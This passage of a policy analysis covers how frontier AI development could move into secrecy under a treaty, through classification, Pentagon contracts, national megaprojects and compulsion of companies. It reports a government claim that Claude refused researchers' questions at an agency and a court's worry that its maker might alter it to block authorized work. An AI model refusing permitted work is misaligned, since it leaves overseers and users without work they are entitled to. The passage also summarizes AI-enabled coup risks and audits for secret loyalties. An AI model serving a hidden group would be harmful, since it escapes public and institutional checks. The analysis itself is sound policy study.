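A secrecy law meant to keep dangerous methods from spreading could also help a government hide its own violations. If publishing a banned method were a crime, an employee who discovered a prohibited government project might not be able to prove it without breaking the law. Insiders exposed several earlier programs, and Russia arrested Vil Mirzayanov for describing its nerve agents. Declassification requests are a poor substitute for insiders. According to the Information Security Oversight Office, the American panel that hears appeals of these requests had more than 1,200 cases waiting in August 2026, over half of them because an agency had missed its deadlines.

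Supporters of a treaty can reply that governments can clear inspectors to see secrets. The IAEA did something similar in South Africa, which announced in 1993 that it had built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them. The agency added weapons experts from nuclear-armed states to its inspection team. These experts already knew how to make a bomb, so they could examine sensitive designs without learning how to make one.

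American and Chinese AI experts could likewise inspect each other's work, but they might learn more from it than the weapons experts did. A nuclear inspector can weigh uranium without seeing a warhead design, while an AI inspector might have to read a company's training code to tell whether it uses a banned method. If the code contained an advance that the inspector's country lacked, a government could refuse to show it just to protect that advance, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether the government was cheating. Inspectors who check only chips and computation would avoid this problem but might miss banned research that needs few chips.

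American policy already leaves the rules for foreign access to AI models unclear. In June 2026, President Trump ordered an NSA-led group to write a framework under which AI companies would give the government access to new models before release. Officials did not publish the framework, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the government might have to change the framework before foreign inspectors could examine those models.

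Even if cleared inspectors found a violation, the public would have to take their word for it. The accusing government might be unable to publish its evidence, as the United States was for years with the 9M729 missile.

### How fast and how likely

Voluntary secrecy could begin within weeks. In 1940, well before the Manhattan Project, American physicists agreed to send papers on uranium fission to a committee before publishing them. AI companies have also cooperated quickly with informal requests. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* reports that, under Trump's framework, the government asks them to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release. De Mooy sees no legal basis for the process, only government pressure and the companies' judgment, probably, that resisting would be worse for them.

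A law making AI research born secret would take longer. Congress took about ten months to pass the Atomic Energy Act after members introduced the first bill in October 1945, even though the government already owned most of the secrets. AI companies own their secrets and would probably fight such a law in Congress and the courts. A disaster or a war could speed up its passage.

Recent official statements are mixed. In June 2026, CIA Director John Ratcliffe compared the most powerful AI models to digital nuclear weapons. Two months later, the White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) called for protecting sensitive research without unduly slowing innovation. It accepts that countries may benefit from mutual restraint in some areas, such as biological and chemical weapons, but names AI as a field the United States should lead. Broad classification of private AI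 research therefore seems unlikely soon. Informal limits on publication and secrecy under government contracts are much more likely.

China might move faster, because its secrecy law gives officials wider powers and its courts would be unlikely to stop them.

Formal classification might change little that outsiders can see, because companies already withhold most of their frontier methods. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it declined to disclose the model's size, training compute or other training details. A halt in publication can be a sign of secret work. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on fission and wrote to Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. A foreign analyst would learn much less if an AI company that already published little stopped altogether.

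Companies still publish safety test results and describe some of their failures, and their employees can talk to journalists, testify to legislators or move to a competitor. A classification law could restrict all of this, and outsiders would notice those restrictions even if the law kept very few additional training methods out of print.

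## Classified contracts between the Pentagon and AI companies

The US government does not need a new law to keep research it pays for secret. A company that signs a classified contract agrees to keep the work secret, and the company's ownership does not change. Four frontier AI developers made agreements with the Pentagon in 2025, and several companies have since agreed to put their models on its classified networks. There is no public evidence that any of them has trained a new frontier model in secret.

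### The 2025 agreements and the 2026 strategy

On July 14, 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each (CDAO, 2025). The companies would build prototypes for military, intelligence and office work, including AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents that the news site sued the government to obtain. Under these agreements, the Pentagon could give the companies test datasets and briefings on its missions, threats and plans. The companies would brief officials on their models and what future ones might do, sometimes in classified meetings. The contracts also called for "iterative refinement of frontier AI models"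 in areas such as intelligence analysis and autonomous systems. Later versions added more products, but the government blacked out their descriptions, so outsiders could know that a company worked for the military without knowing everything it was building.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a new AI strategy on January 9, 2026. The public memorandum (Department of War, 2026) lists seven projects and mentions others in a classified annex. One of the seven, GenAI.mil, would offer leading AI models to three million military and civilian staff at all classification levels.

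Hegseth also gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services, and he wanted suppliers to deliver their newest models within 30 days of public release. He ordered work on technical standards for secure data centers. According to Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026), the memorandum also required the military's branches to make their data centrally available for AI training.

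### The break with Anthropic

*The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) notes that Anthropic's Claude models were the first frontier models on classified military networks. Early in 2026, the Pentagon sought the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic wanted the contract to rule out fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The talks collapsed in February. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude, and Hegseth called Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label officials had normally reserved for companies tied to foreign adversaries.

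Hegseth formalized the designation on March 3 under two separate laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In August, a federal judge in California ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for criticizing the department's views on AI. On September 25, the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one.

The two rulings are compatible. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the California judge read one law as requiring a bad motive by the supplier, while the appeals court found no such requirement in the other. The government had shown that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic considered a possible military operation a breach of its terms of use. The appeals court's majority thought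 the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to block authorized work. The court's ruling lets the Pentagon stop contractors from using Claude in military work but does not bar other federal agencies from using it, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

In October, Anthropic asked the court to reconsider. It argued that the decision would expose American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on November 18. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

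The Pentagon took months to replace Claude. The Intercept cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that American forces used Claude to identify targets in Iran after Hegseth's ban. In September, officials expected to move all classified work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC on November 20 that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities", according to *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a post on the partisan site Freedom Bunker.

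Anthropic's refusal delayed the Pentagon but did not keep frontier AI off its secret networks, because competitors were willing to take its place.

### The companies that replaced Claude

On February 27, OpenAI agreed to classified use of its models. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the company said it would provide the models only through the cloud, run its own safety systems and involve staff with security clearances. It ruled out using them to conduct mass domestic surveillance, direct autonomous weapons or make high-stakes automated decisions.

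The contract language OpenAI published is looser than this list. It permits use for "all lawful purposes" and forbids the AI from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood at signing, so later changes could not weaken the limits.

On March 2, the company announced stronger language on surveillance and said it would need a new agreement to serve intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quoted a milder requirement, "a follow-on modification" to the existing contract.

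Outsiders have had trouble checking the contract terms. The government blacked out an entire section on "System Oversight" in the version of the contract it later released. Another document called for an OpenAI model with "minimal refusal rates", meaning one that would rarely turn down a military request. Biddle (2026) reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that a government lawyer first confirmed that this document was the signed contract and then withdrew the confirmation. OpenAI said the text came from a draft and that it had rejected the clause.

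Google and xAI also reached agreements for classified networks. On May 1, the Pentagon announced deals with seven companies: Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Nvidia and Reflection make open models, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (2026). Users can download an open model's weights, so the Pentagon could run and adapt a copy without the developer's continued help.

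New suppliers can also start sooner. Approval for classified networks once took 18 months or more and now takes less than three, according to industry participants cited by PYMNTS.

### How a contract makes AI work secret

To do classified work, a company needs a facility clearance, and a government agency or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor it. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency then examines the company's ownership and requires its top managers to hold personal clearances. If foreign investors have influence over the company, it may have to put its classified work under a separate board of cleared Americans. Officials must also approve the rooms and computers that will hold classified information.

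Employees need clearances of their own, which the government normally gives only to US citizens. A cleared engineer may see only the classified information that their job requires. Cleared employees sign a lifelong nondisclosure agreement and can go to prison for revealing secrets.

The contract sets out which information is classified, at what level, and where the company may keep it. The company needs approval before publishing anything about the work and must impose the same rules on subcontractors.

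For its most sensitive work, the Pentagon can create a special access program, which admits only people on an approved list. It can hide even the program's existence from the public. The law requires the Pentagon to report on such programs to the congressional defense committees, but the defense secretary can limit the most sensitive reports to each committee's chair and senior minority member. A handful of legislators might therefore be the only people outside the executive branch and its contractors who know about a secret AI training project.

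Control of the weights depends on the contract and on how the company trained the model. OpenAI's cloud arrangement keeps its models on servers where the company runs the safety systems. But a model trained on classified reports might repeat them, so officials would almost certainly classify its weights. The company could still own the original model but be unable to sell, publish or move the classified version.

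These contracts rest on existing procurement laws and executive orders, so the government needs money from Congress and the company's consent, but not a new law like the Atomic Energy Act. The Pentagon is also trying to simplify the process. On October 27, Michael ordered an advisory board to study how commercial AI suppliers get facilities, accounts and security approval on classified networks, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Review of Commercial AI, Cloud on Classified Networks*.

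### Using, adapting and training models in secret

The table compares what the public record shows with the limits in the draft treaty that Scher and colleagues proposed.

| Secret work | Public evidence by December 2026 | Limit in the draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Running a finished model | Well documented | No compute limit, but large clusters must be in declared facilities |
| Adapting a model on secret data | Planned, with completion unconfirmed | 10²³ FLOP of post-training |
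| Training a new frontier model | None | 10²⁴ FLOP |

A trained model can read a secret report and answer questions about it without any change to its weights. In March 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was discussing plans to go further and let companies train military versions of their models on classified data. beSpacific's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data* quotes the magazine's warning that surveillance reports or battlefield assessments could become embedded in the models. If so, a user cleared for one subject might extract secrets about another.

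According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, an accredited data center would combine a copy of the company's model with the data. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with clearance. Officials planned to start with unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images. In September, Vincent reported early deployments of "military-tuned" frontier models, but this does not establish that anyone trained them on classified data.

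Adapting a model in this way might not break the draft treaty. A common approximation for training compute is

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where tokens are the short pieces of text that a model processes. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on one billion tokens of reports would take about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, far below the limit for post-training. It would take about 170 billion tokens to reach 10²³ FLOP. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards for success, could use much more computation.

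Training a new frontier model would require a far larger project. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government, has a cluster of 248 H100s in Virginia for training government language models (MITRE 2026). Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions, these chips could reach the draft's 10²⁴ FLOP limit in about seven weeks, but a 10²⁶ FLOP run would take them about 13 years. Finishing the larger run in 100 days would require about 12,000 H100s, which would cost around $375 million at 2025 prices. That is nearly twice the ceiling of a single 2025 agreement, although renting the chips would be cheaper.

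The lack of evidence for secret frontier training is only modest evidence against it, because some products in the known contracts are redacted and a well-run special access program might leave no public trace. A stronger reason to doubt that such a project exists is that the Pentagon has had little need for one while companies supply it with their newest models.

### How a treaty could change the incentives

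No treaty limited AI when the Pentagon and the companies made these agreements. Military demand and rivalry with China were enough to bring finished models onto secret networks, so restrictions did not cause this secrecy.

A treaty might still give the Pentagon and AI companies a reason to train new models in secret. Hegseth's 30-day rule depends on companies continuing to release better models. If a treaty stopped them, the Pentagon would lose its source of new models and the companies would lose a large market. A secret training contract could give the Pentagon its models and bring the companies some revenue. This is speculation about incentives, since no official is known to have proposed such a contract.

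Contract secrecy could hide a prohibited training run from the public, most legislators and most of the company's own staff, but it would not give the company a right to keep out treaty inspectors. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, inspectors could count even military AI chips and check their connections without reading any secret documents. To hide a large run, the government would have to mislead the inspectors or keep chips off the register.

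The draft's lighter physical inspection of military sites would make it easier to move frontier development into classified programs. A commercial data center with one classified contract might claim the same treatment, and the exception could then spread to much of the American AI industry. Inspectors would need rules that limit the exception to the rooms where classified work takes place.

Companies with military business might also resist close inspection. Caroline Zier, who leads OpenAI's national security initiatives, urged caution in US-China AI talks on November 2. She advised negotiators to consider what information they could expect in return for what they shared, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

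### What could hold a company back

A frontier developer would find it hard to set aside thousands of chips for a classified project without being noticed. Many developers rent computing power from cloud companies, whose technicians and other customers might notice if a large block of chips became unavailable. Amazon and Microsoft could do this more easily because they have long worked with the military in classified environments and could put the project in a separate building.

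Clearance rules would keep most of the company's foreign researchers off a secret project, while their American colleagues moved into restricted rooms to work on it.

Investors might also question a company's classified work. Anthropic listed its shares on November 19 at a valuation of almost $2 trillion. American securities rules let companies leave classified information out of public filings, but shareholders could still see heavy spending on computing that produced no new product. A government contract that covered the full cost would remove much of the pressure from investors.

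Employees can object too. In 2018, thousands of Google workers protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analyzing drone video, and Google let the contract expire. Google later dropped its ban on AI for weapons and surveillance, and OpenAI dropped its ban on military uses, so staff objections seem to restrain companies less than before. A request to violate a treaty might provoke more resistance than ordinary military work, and a few employees might tell outsiders.

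A company can refuse to sign a classified contract. Anthropic lost its Pentagon business by refusing, but the government did not force it to change Claude. Officials determined to get a secret training run could look for another supplier or try to compel the company under the Defense Production Act, a law for directing private industry.

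## National AI megaprojects

A government that did not want to depend on companies could direct frontier development itself, as the United States did with the atomic bomb. American officials have cited that example since 2024, but no publicly known American program trains frontier models under government direction.

### From a prediction to official advice

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI had recently fired, published a series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. He expected AI systems to take over AI research and produce superintelligence before the end of the decade. He thought no startup could do this safely, and that the US government would have some form of project by 2027 or 2028. He predicted that a few hundred leading researchers would move to a secure site, and that companies might take part through contracts, much as aircraft makers work for the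 Pentagon. He expected officials to act because they had recognized the technology's military importance, whether or not a treaty existed.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an advisory body, brought the idea to Congress that November in *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies*, a chapter of its annual report. The commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI that at least matches humans in all cognitive domains. It wanted Congress to fund leading AI, cloud and data center companies and let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with them. It also wanted the defense secretary to give AI equipment a "DX rating", the top priority for U.S. defense orders. Suppliers must fill DX orders before all others, so the project could get chips ahead of commercial customers.

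The commission based its recommendation on competition with China, although it judged that the United States already led in AI models and total computing power. It did not call for secrecy or government ownership. Congress does not appear to have created the program, but Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025 (Gibbons, 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*).

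### What a secure project would need

Gladstone AI, an American security firm, spent a year studying how the government could protect a superintelligence project, and interviewed more than 100 specialists, including AI researchers, intelligence professionals and data center executives. Its report, *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), concluded that Chinese intelligence had almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company. Outsiders cannot easily check this claim, because it rests partly on unnamed insiders and parts of the public version are blacked out.

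The table sets their main findings beside signs that a foreign analyst might notice.

| Requirement | Gladstone's finding | Possible sign of a project |
|---|---|---|
| Site | The project needs a new data center with security built in from the start | Construction that satellites can see |
| Power | The site may need about a gigawatt | New power lines, generators and cooling equipment |
| Equipment | Key parts come from China, and Taiwan does most chip fabrication and packaging | Very large orders, or a sudden change of suppliers |
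| Staff | Many frontier researchers are Chinese nationals | Researchers who leave, change jobs or stop publishing |

A gigawatt could run roughly 700,000 H100s if each used about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling. Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions, these chips could perform about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, or 6,000 times the limit in their draft treaty. The chips alone would cost about $22 billion at 2025 prices. The site would be some 70 times larger than the clusters that Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find.

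Harris and Harris warn that Chinese-made components could let China spy on a data center or sabotage it. Replacing those suppliers would take years, so the government would have to choose between starting quickly with suspect equipment and falling behind while it waited for safer parts.

Clearance rules would keep Chinese nationals off the project, but they would not remove every insider threat, because China also uses family and financial ties to recruit American citizens.

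All these measures would help protect the project's models and methods from theft. They would do little to hide its existence, and a new site or a purge of foreign staff would make it easier to notice. A government that cared most about concealment might use an existing commercial data center and accept weaker security.

### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission on November 24, 2025. His order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), compares the effort's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. The White House's *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery* (2025) instead cites the Apollo moon program, a huge project that the government publicized around the world.

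Trump ordered the energy secretary to combine the Department of Energy's supercomputers, scientific data and laboratory equipment into one platform. Researchers would use it to train scientific foundation models, general models for fields such as biology or materials science, and to build AI agents that test hypotheses. The secretary had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges and 270 days to try to demonstrate the platform on one of them.

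The order made this work depend on congressional appropriations. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that after a year, about 15 agencies had committed more than $5 billion, some of which may come from existing programs. Companies had committed another $2.5 billion in computing power, access to models and other help. Both houses of Congress rejected a White House request for a $1.2 billion budget for the department's AI and quantum office. A Senate draft would limit Genesis-related work in three of the department's offices to about $468 million, around 2 percent of what the chips for a gigawatt site cost.

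The Department of Energy chose 297 Genesis Mission projects in the first year, according to its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). In October 2026 it made twelve larger awards, totaling $159 million, for projects on subjects such as fusion, rare-earth extraction and the structure of RNA, according to Executive Gov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects*.

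Part of the mission appears to be classified. The order requires the platform and its outside partners to follow classification rules, and it requires the department to vet users. In *The Genesis Mission*, Jamison (2026) writes that the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American warheads, "will focus on classified AI development". This claim is one sentence in a trade publication and does not describe the models or their cost. If it is right, Genesis includes a classified program whose existence the government acknowledges.

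There is no public evidence that Genesis trains frontier models. Its researchers use models that companies have already trained, through a gateway shown in FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform*. The mission's first model, Genesis-Science-1, is for scientific computing. Arcee AI (2026) announced that it would train the model and find the computing power, while the national laboratories would supply reviewed data and test the results. Arcee plans to let anyone download the weights, so this part of Genesis is not an example of secret development.

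A treaty with a low compute threshold could still restrict such a model. Training a model with 20 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, for example, would take about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly above the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft. The treaty body could approve the run as safe scientific work. A government might then hide prohibited training inside the approved program, much as the Soviet Union hid weapons work inside a real biotechnology industry. The Energy Department's laboratories would offer good cover because they already combine open science, powerful computers and nuclear secrets.

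### The Super Intelligence Force

The Super Intelligence Force is a policy task force that Trump announced on October 4, 2026. He chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* notes that the task force will not function as an AI research laboratory.

Trump's "Super Intelligence Force" has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and recommend what role the federal government should have. The group's reported charter proposes studying whether AI companies should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. At its first meeting, the group asked the president's science advisers to examine cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of AI models, according to *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026)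 in RedState, a partisan outlet. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reports that the Justice Department created a separate task force in November to protect American AI from foreign states and criminals.

The Super Intelligence Force has no publicly known budget or classified component, and it is not known to train any models. Its members will probably discuss classified information, since an intelligence chief is in charge. That falls far short of running a secret AI project, though they could recommend one. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) quotes Clayton as saying that "the risk of not being first is high".

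### What the Manhattan Project kept secret

The US Army took over the atomic bomb project in 1942 and tested a bomb in July 1945. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak and cost about $2 billion, or roughly $35 billion in today's money. Oak Ridge, a town that the Army built in Tennessee for uranium enrichment, grew to about 75,000 residents.

Most Manhattan Project workers knew little beyond their own tasks. Wartime censors asked newspapers not to mention atomic research, and only a few congressional leaders learned what the project's money was for. Harry Truman received a full briefing only after he became president in April 1945.

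Joseph Stalin already knew about the American atomic bomb project when Truman told him about a powerful new weapon in July 1945. A Soviet agent in London had passed on British plans for a bomb in 1941, before the U.S. Army took over the American project, and the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall later supplied information from the Los Alamos laboratory.

The Army hid the atomic bomb project from the American public for about three years but failed to hide it from the Soviet Union, which later became the country's main rival. Soviet knowledge of the project did not stop it, because the Soviet Union was fighting Germany as an American ally and had no practical way to interfere. China would have more options against an American AI project today, including cyberattacks, limits on supplies and a larger program of its own.

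Soviet intelligence learned about the American atomic bomb from people and documents, and had no satellites to photograph the enormous sites. A modern rival could use satellite images as well as people and documents. If Harris and Harris are right about Chinese espionage, China would already have some sources in place when an American project began.

### The dispute over a central project

Supporters of a central project expect it to improve both security and safety. A government site could use protections that companies consider too slow or expensive. If American developers pooled their work, they would also have less reason to rush safety tests to beat each other. Harris and Harris add that officials currently know too little about what the companies' models can do.

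Critics worry about what the project's leaders could do with a monopoly. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn that a small group with exclusive control of advanced AI could use it to seize power. They advise governments to avoid centralizing development unless doing so is necessary to reduce other risks, and to protect any central project against a coup. Their main safeguards would apply to companies too:

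- rules that require AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup
- independent tests and audits for secret loyalties, meaning hidden tendencies to serve one person or group
- security measures that bind even the project's leaders
- access to the AI systems, and to information about them, for several independent institutions

Harris and Harris also want a system like the nuclear chain of command, so that no one person or group could use superintelligence unchecked. They propose eventually giving the public access to its benefits. Classification would make most of these safeguards harder to apply.

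*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes that the United States and its allies carry out frontier training in a joint public-private project. An international agency would certify each country's AI rules, and countries without certification could not import advanced chips. Belfield thinks this would be more legitimate and less threatening than a project run by one state or company. Partner governments with staff in the project would also be hard to deceive. But China would not be part of the project and might see it as an American project with additional funding.

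Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rivals would sabotage a US AI megaproject before it could succeed. Satellites could easily observe its data centers, and China would see it as an attempt at lasting dominance. The sabotage might start with cyberattacks and, in the extreme case, escalate to bombing the data centers. The paper calls this standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" and suggests that the threat could deter any state from seeking sole control of superintelligence.

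Hendrycks and his co-authors assume that a rival could recognize the decisive project in time and would risk a war to stop it. Recognizing it may be hard if the project looks like an ordinary commercial data center or if its main advance comes from better algorithms. The threat of attack would also give a government a reason to hide or scatter its work, as Iraq did after Israel bombed Osirak. If Hendrycks and his co-authors are right about sabotage, the threat of it could push AI development into secrecy even without a treaty.

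Gibbons objects to the nuclear comparison itself. She accepts that it draws attention to how much power one person can hold, since a president can order a nuclear launch and a chief executive can release a dangerous AI model. But a released model does its harm later, through the many people who use it, and nuclear weapons are not released to the public. She wants the US government to have time to address these threats, and a crash program could shorten that time.

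The comparison with the Manhattan Project is also misleading because several companies already sell frontier AI, so the US government can use their models without organizing a similar project. In 1942, the government had to organize the work to get an atomic bomb because no company sold one.

### Whether a treaty would make a megaproject more likely

No binding limit on frontier AI was in place at any step from Aschenbrenner's prediction to the Super Intelligence Force, and the most common motive was fear of losing to China. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission notes that China built an atomic bomb in 1964 through a national effort, Project 596. Both Project 596 and the Manhattan Project succeeded before the NPT existed, so rivalry alone can produce a megaproject. It has not visibly produced one for frontier AI in the United States, probably because private companies have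 advanced quickly with their own money.

If a treaty stopped those companies, an American government that still wanted better models might have to develop them itself. But the main argument for an American project would be weaker if the treaty also gave Washington good evidence that China had stopped. A treaty with trusted inspections would therefore probably make a megaproject less likely, while one with weak inspections might make it more likely. The danger could be greatest if the treaty collapsed, because both governments might then start large projects at once.

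A project on Gladstone's scale would be much easier to run as a classified program whose existence is known than as a covert one. The government could acknowledge a new data center while classifying its models and methods, as it does with warhead design. Under a treaty with chip registers, it would struggle to explain hundreds of thousands of missing chips or a new gigawatt site closed to inspectors. A government that meant to cheat would more likely choose a far smaller project, or run the prohibited training inside a large data center that inspectors already knew about.

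## Nationalizing or compelling AI companies

Nationalization means the government takes ownership of a company, while compulsion forces the company to do certain work but leaves it with its owners. A US government that could not get the AI it wanted through contracts might consider either. Congress could authorize a takeover, but a president who tried one alone would probably lose in court. In practice, the government has more power to direct a company's work than to take the company over, and it has used more of that power since 2023.

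### Buying or seizing a company

The US government can buy shares from willing owners. In August 2025, it took a 10 percent stake in the chipmaker Intel for about $10 billion, according to Dolan's Reuters column *Automatic for the people?*. Buying a whole frontier developer would cost far more. Anthropic's valuation of almost $2 trillion in November 2026 was more than 50 times the cost of the Manhattan Project in today's money. Congress would have to approve the purchase, almost certainly after a public debate.

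Congress could also pass a law to take a company from unwilling owners. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay them just compensation, which normally means market value, so a seizure would override the owners' refusal but not lower the price. Congress did something similar to a whole technology in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made the government the sole owner of fissile material and the plants that produced it in quantity. That cost little because the government had already built nearly all of those plants during the war, whereas frontier AI belongs to private investors, whom the government would have to compensate.

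A president cannot seize an industry on his own authority. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The companies sued, and in June the Supreme Court ruled against him 6–3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that Truman needed authority from Congress or the Constitution and had neither. The Defense Production Act did let presidents requisition property at the time, but Truman's lawyers thought its procedure was too slow and did not rely on it. Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog.

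Judges have since relied heavily on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson. He argued that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the president acts against its wishes. If Congress had written an AI treaty's limits into American law, a president who seized a company to train prohibited models would be in the weakest position. But courts can stop a seizure only if someone challenges it, and a company that privately welcomed the work might never sue.

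Owners can sometimes also demand compensation for regulation. Courts consider the economic loss, the investors' reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action. *The Nationalization of AI Labs*, an unsigned web page, suggests that compute caps or forced sharing of models could lead to such claims. Companies might therefore sue over a treaty that stopped them from training frontier models. The treaty would probably also reduce their market value, making them cheaper for a government to buy.

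### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president direct parts of a company's production without owning it. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains that under Title I, the president can make companies accept federal contracts and fill them before other orders. Title III authorizes loans, purchases and subsidies for companies that expand production.

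Before using Title I of the Defense Production Act, the president must find that a material is scarce and essential to national defense, and that the government cannot meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. Chips fit this description better than a trained model, because anyone who has the model's weights can copy it. In the personal newsletter *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard notes that governments have used the act to redirect physical goods, such as medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic. jhallard adds that AI developers increasingly resemble heavy industry because they control so much land, electricity and computing hardware.

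Title I of the Defense Production Act is less suited to making a company invent something. Under Commerce Department rules, a supplier can reject a priority order for an item or service it does not supply. An AI company could argue that it sells access to finished models and has never offered to train a new frontier model for a customer. Even if that argument failed, its researchers could resign. The criminal penalty for willfully disobeying an order is at most a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. Managers would have more reason to fear prison, or the loss of other government business, than the fine.

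The Pentagon threatened to use the act against Anthropic during their dispute in early 2026. *Fortune*'s AI editor said this would have been "a sort of soft nationalization of Anthropic's production pipeline", in remarks reposted on the discussion site SoylentNews. The Pentagon instead labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, so the courts did not have to decide whether Title I can override a company's limits on how the military uses its models.

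The government could use Title III to pay a willing company to build more computing capacity, but large payments would be hard to hide from Congress. Purchases and subsidies worth more than $50 million for a single industrial shortfall normally require an act of Congress, and the chips for a 100-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost several times that. H.R. 7688, a House bill, would drop this requirement, and officials would only have to notify the responsible committees about spending above $100 million.

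The bill would also limit Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. A House committee approved the bill 41–0 in April 2026. The limit might matter little for AI, because a president can declare a national emergency without asking Congress.

Congress also has to keep renewing the act. It lapsed in October and November 2025, and most of its powers were due to expire again on September 30, 2026. Mondaq's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* reports that a stopgap law extended various expiring powers until December 11. The extension probably covered the act, since Trump invoked the act in October to spend $150 million on fuel production, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas*. During a lapse, agencies cannot issue new priority contracts but can arguably place new orders under existing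 ones, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*.

### Soft nationalization

In 2024, researchers Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke argued that the US government would probably not take over AI companies in one step. They expected officials to add partial controls as security worries grew, and called this "soft nationalization". The government might begin with reporting rules and inspections. Later it might require security clearances, approve large training runs, put representatives on company boards or decide who gets computing power. Cheng and Katzke saw full ownership as a last resort, partly because American policymakers tend to believe that private competition keeps the country ahead.

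The term usefully describes how control can accumulate, but it is too broad. Banks and drug companies also face inspections and licensing, but few people would call them nationalized. Kalash (*Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, 2026) counts subsidies and dependence on government contracts as nationalization and concludes that it has already begun. That definition would also include many defense contractors.

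The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, written in mid-2026, found that soft nationalization was already under way in the United States but formal nationalization was not close. It describes a likely escalation in which officials first learn more about the companies' models and large computing clusters, then demand a say over certain training runs and releases, and then bring companies into classified development and put selected models in secure facilities. A takeover would become a serious option only if these measures failed or a crisis occurred.

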